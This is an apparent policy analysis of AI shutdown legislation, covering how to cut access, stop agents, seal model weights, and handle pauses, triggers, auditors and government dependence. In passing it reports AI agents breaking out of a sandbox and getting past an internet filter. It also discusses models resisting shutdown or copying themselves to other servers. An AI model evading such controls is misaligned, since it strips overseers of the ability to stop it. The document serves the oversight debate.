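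Part of a shutdown is ending customers' access to the model. The developer closes its website, its app and the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Any cloud company that resells the model also has to stop offering it. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a developer can end access within hours of receiving an official letter. Anyone can check whether access has ended by sending the model a request, though officials should try several kinds of account in case the developer is still serving a few large customers.

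Of the possible interventions, a shutdown harms dependent users most. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, advises companies that rely on one US provider for critical operations to prepare contingency plans. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider making developers move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That works only if the users have tested the replacement. An unfamiliar model might give a hospital's software subtly wrong answers, which could be more dangerous than an obvious outage.

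An agent is harder to shut down than a model alone, because it also includes the programs, passwords and accounts the model uses. Stopping the model does not cancel a payment the agent has scheduled or remove code it has left on someone else's server. The developer also has to end the programs that call the model, cancel the agent's passwords and warn every organisation whose systems the agent entered, which then has to clean its own machines. Customers must do the same as the developer for agents on their own computers. An inspector could compare the developer's logs with the affected organisations' records.

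Shutting down a model suddenly can also do harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records between databases might leave some records in both and others in neither. A shutdown plan therefore needs a list of tasks that a person must finish or reverse.

The final step is to secure the copies of the weights held in the developer's storage, in backups and by the cloud companies that run the model. Officials shouldn't have them deleted, because investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve them. One safe way to do this is to encrypt the files and split the key between the developer and the cloud company, so that neither can start the model alone. Customers with a copy on their own machines would no longer be able to use it.

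An inspector can check that each known copy is sealed but can't prove that there are no others. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection can move in about 13 minutes. California's experts accept that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan. The initiative exempts a model once its developer has openly published the weights, but it would require a risk assessment before publication. That is the right time for the assessment, because an order to the developer would achieve little after the weights are published.

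California's plan has better checks than the federal bill on whether shutdown procedures work. Independent testers would regularly try out each developer's procedures and check whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The federal bill requires developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but it requires officials to verify compliance only after they have issued an order, when a failed shutdown would be disastrous.

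### What the companies stopped on their own

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took some of these steps voluntarily. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. After an agent got past an internet filter on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

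Anthropic reported in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Sales continued during the pauses. OpenAI took in $10bn in the third quarter, when all of its pauses took place, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. The companies had mainly stopped training, testing and internal use, where customers would notice least. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 had nearly the opposite effect, because it took two models away from customers but did not require Anthropic to stop training.

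The pauses are good evidence that a rich developer can survive an interruption of a few weeks to its research. An AI company that told a court a 14-day order would ruin it would have to explain why its competitors had survived longer pauses. But the pauses provide little evidence that anyone can verify a stop, because each company announced its own pause and decided when to end it, and no official had the authority to inspect the servers. The METR and Redwood researchers who visited OpenAI studied what the agents had done in July rather than confirming that a model was off.

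### Vague triggers

A vague trigger for a shutdown lets officials act against a firm they dislike, but a very precise one can exclude dangers that nobody foresaw. Slaughter and May's interview raises the related concern that decisions about AI may depend on the personalities of a few officials. In June, Amazon reportedly took its concerns about Anthropic's model to the Treasury Secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

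The initiative deals with this partly by giving the decision to a seven-member commission. Four different authorities would appoint the members, and nobody could remove them without cause. The commission would also have to define catastrophic harm by regulation, using indicators specific enough to give developers fair notice. Until then, an interim definition would require that a model cause or be about to cause harm such as ten deaths, 100 people in hospital, or a failure that cuts essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over a day.

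The July attack fell far below those numbers. But the initiative also allows an order when someone or something actively circumvents required safety controls, even if there are no casualties. If the law had required OpenAI's sandbox, agents that broke out of it would have met the test. A trigger based on conduct seems better than one based on forecast harm, because officials can use logs to prove that an agent got around a control without having to predict how many people it would have hurt.

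### Regulators without enough experts

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately against cyber intrusions. He also expects rules to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and then stop trying to exceed.

Part of the reply is that under all of these plans, the developer would build the switch and carry out the order, while officials would only decide whether to issue one. Officials would still need people who could assess the evidence within hours. The initiative would let the commission pay more than standard state salaries and charge developers for its costs, which the Legislative Analyst's Office puts in the tens of millions of dollars a year. At $50m a year, the commission would cost about as much as OpenAI spent on research and development per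 day in 2025. The commission may still be unable to hire people away from the developers.

California's report relies more on outside auditors, whom the state would license and require to give regulators their full findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that give them access. The report suggests officials might assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, which would help a good deal.

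However, an early shutdown law could give officials the power to stop a model months before they had approved any auditors to advise them on it. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on shutdown authority. But the executive order gave the state until May 2027 just to publish its procedures and criteria for approving auditors.

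Thierer's second objection is a fair criticism of the audits, since companies do learn to satisfy inspectors, but it is a less convincing reason to do nothing. Developers were already free to compete on safety in July 2026, and OpenAI's sandbox still leaked.

### Moving the work elsewhere

State rules give companies a reason to leave the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks California developers might change their research or investment decisions in response to the initiative, though it considers this uncertain. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so the state could lose a lot if developers left. It also has a good deal of bargaining power, because developers want to hire people who already live there.

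The initiative makes it easier than necessary for developers to avoid the law by leaving California. It covers only companies that have their main frontier research site in the state or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. A developer with its main laboratory in Texas and 99 such staff in San Francisco would be exempt, even if it sold its model to millions of Californians. A rule based on sales in the state would be harder to avoid, but it would give California a weaker claim to regulate tests run in Texas.

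How likely a developer is to relocate depends on the power it faces. It is unlikely to move its offices to avoid a small chance of a two-week emergency order. A lasting cap on self-improving AI would give it more reason to move, because the cap could hold back what the company regards as its most valuable research, and the computers for that research can be almost anywhere.

A federal law would remove the incentive to move to another state. Semafor reported that OpenAI wanted one and that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress in September to act before it adjourned. But federal law would not slow a developer in China. A short pause at one American company would probably make little difference to an international race. A cap lasting years might make a difference, and nobody has proposed a convincing way to check that foreign developers were observing a similar one.

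### Governments that depend on the model

Officials may hesitate to stop a model that their own government uses. The Pentagon wanted Claude enough to threaten, in February 2026, to force Anthropic to supply it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The Director could warn the Secretary about what a shutdown would disrupt, but would also represent some of the model's users.

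Agencies could reduce the problem by keeping a tested replacement for every critical use. Officials would then know before an emergency if a department needed three days to change models. The least restrictive measure might be to stop the agents with internet access and leave an isolated government copy running.

Such exemptions are also dangerous, because governments often want the most capable model with the fewest restrictions. According to Slaughter and May, more than 100 approved American organisations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, four days before the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.
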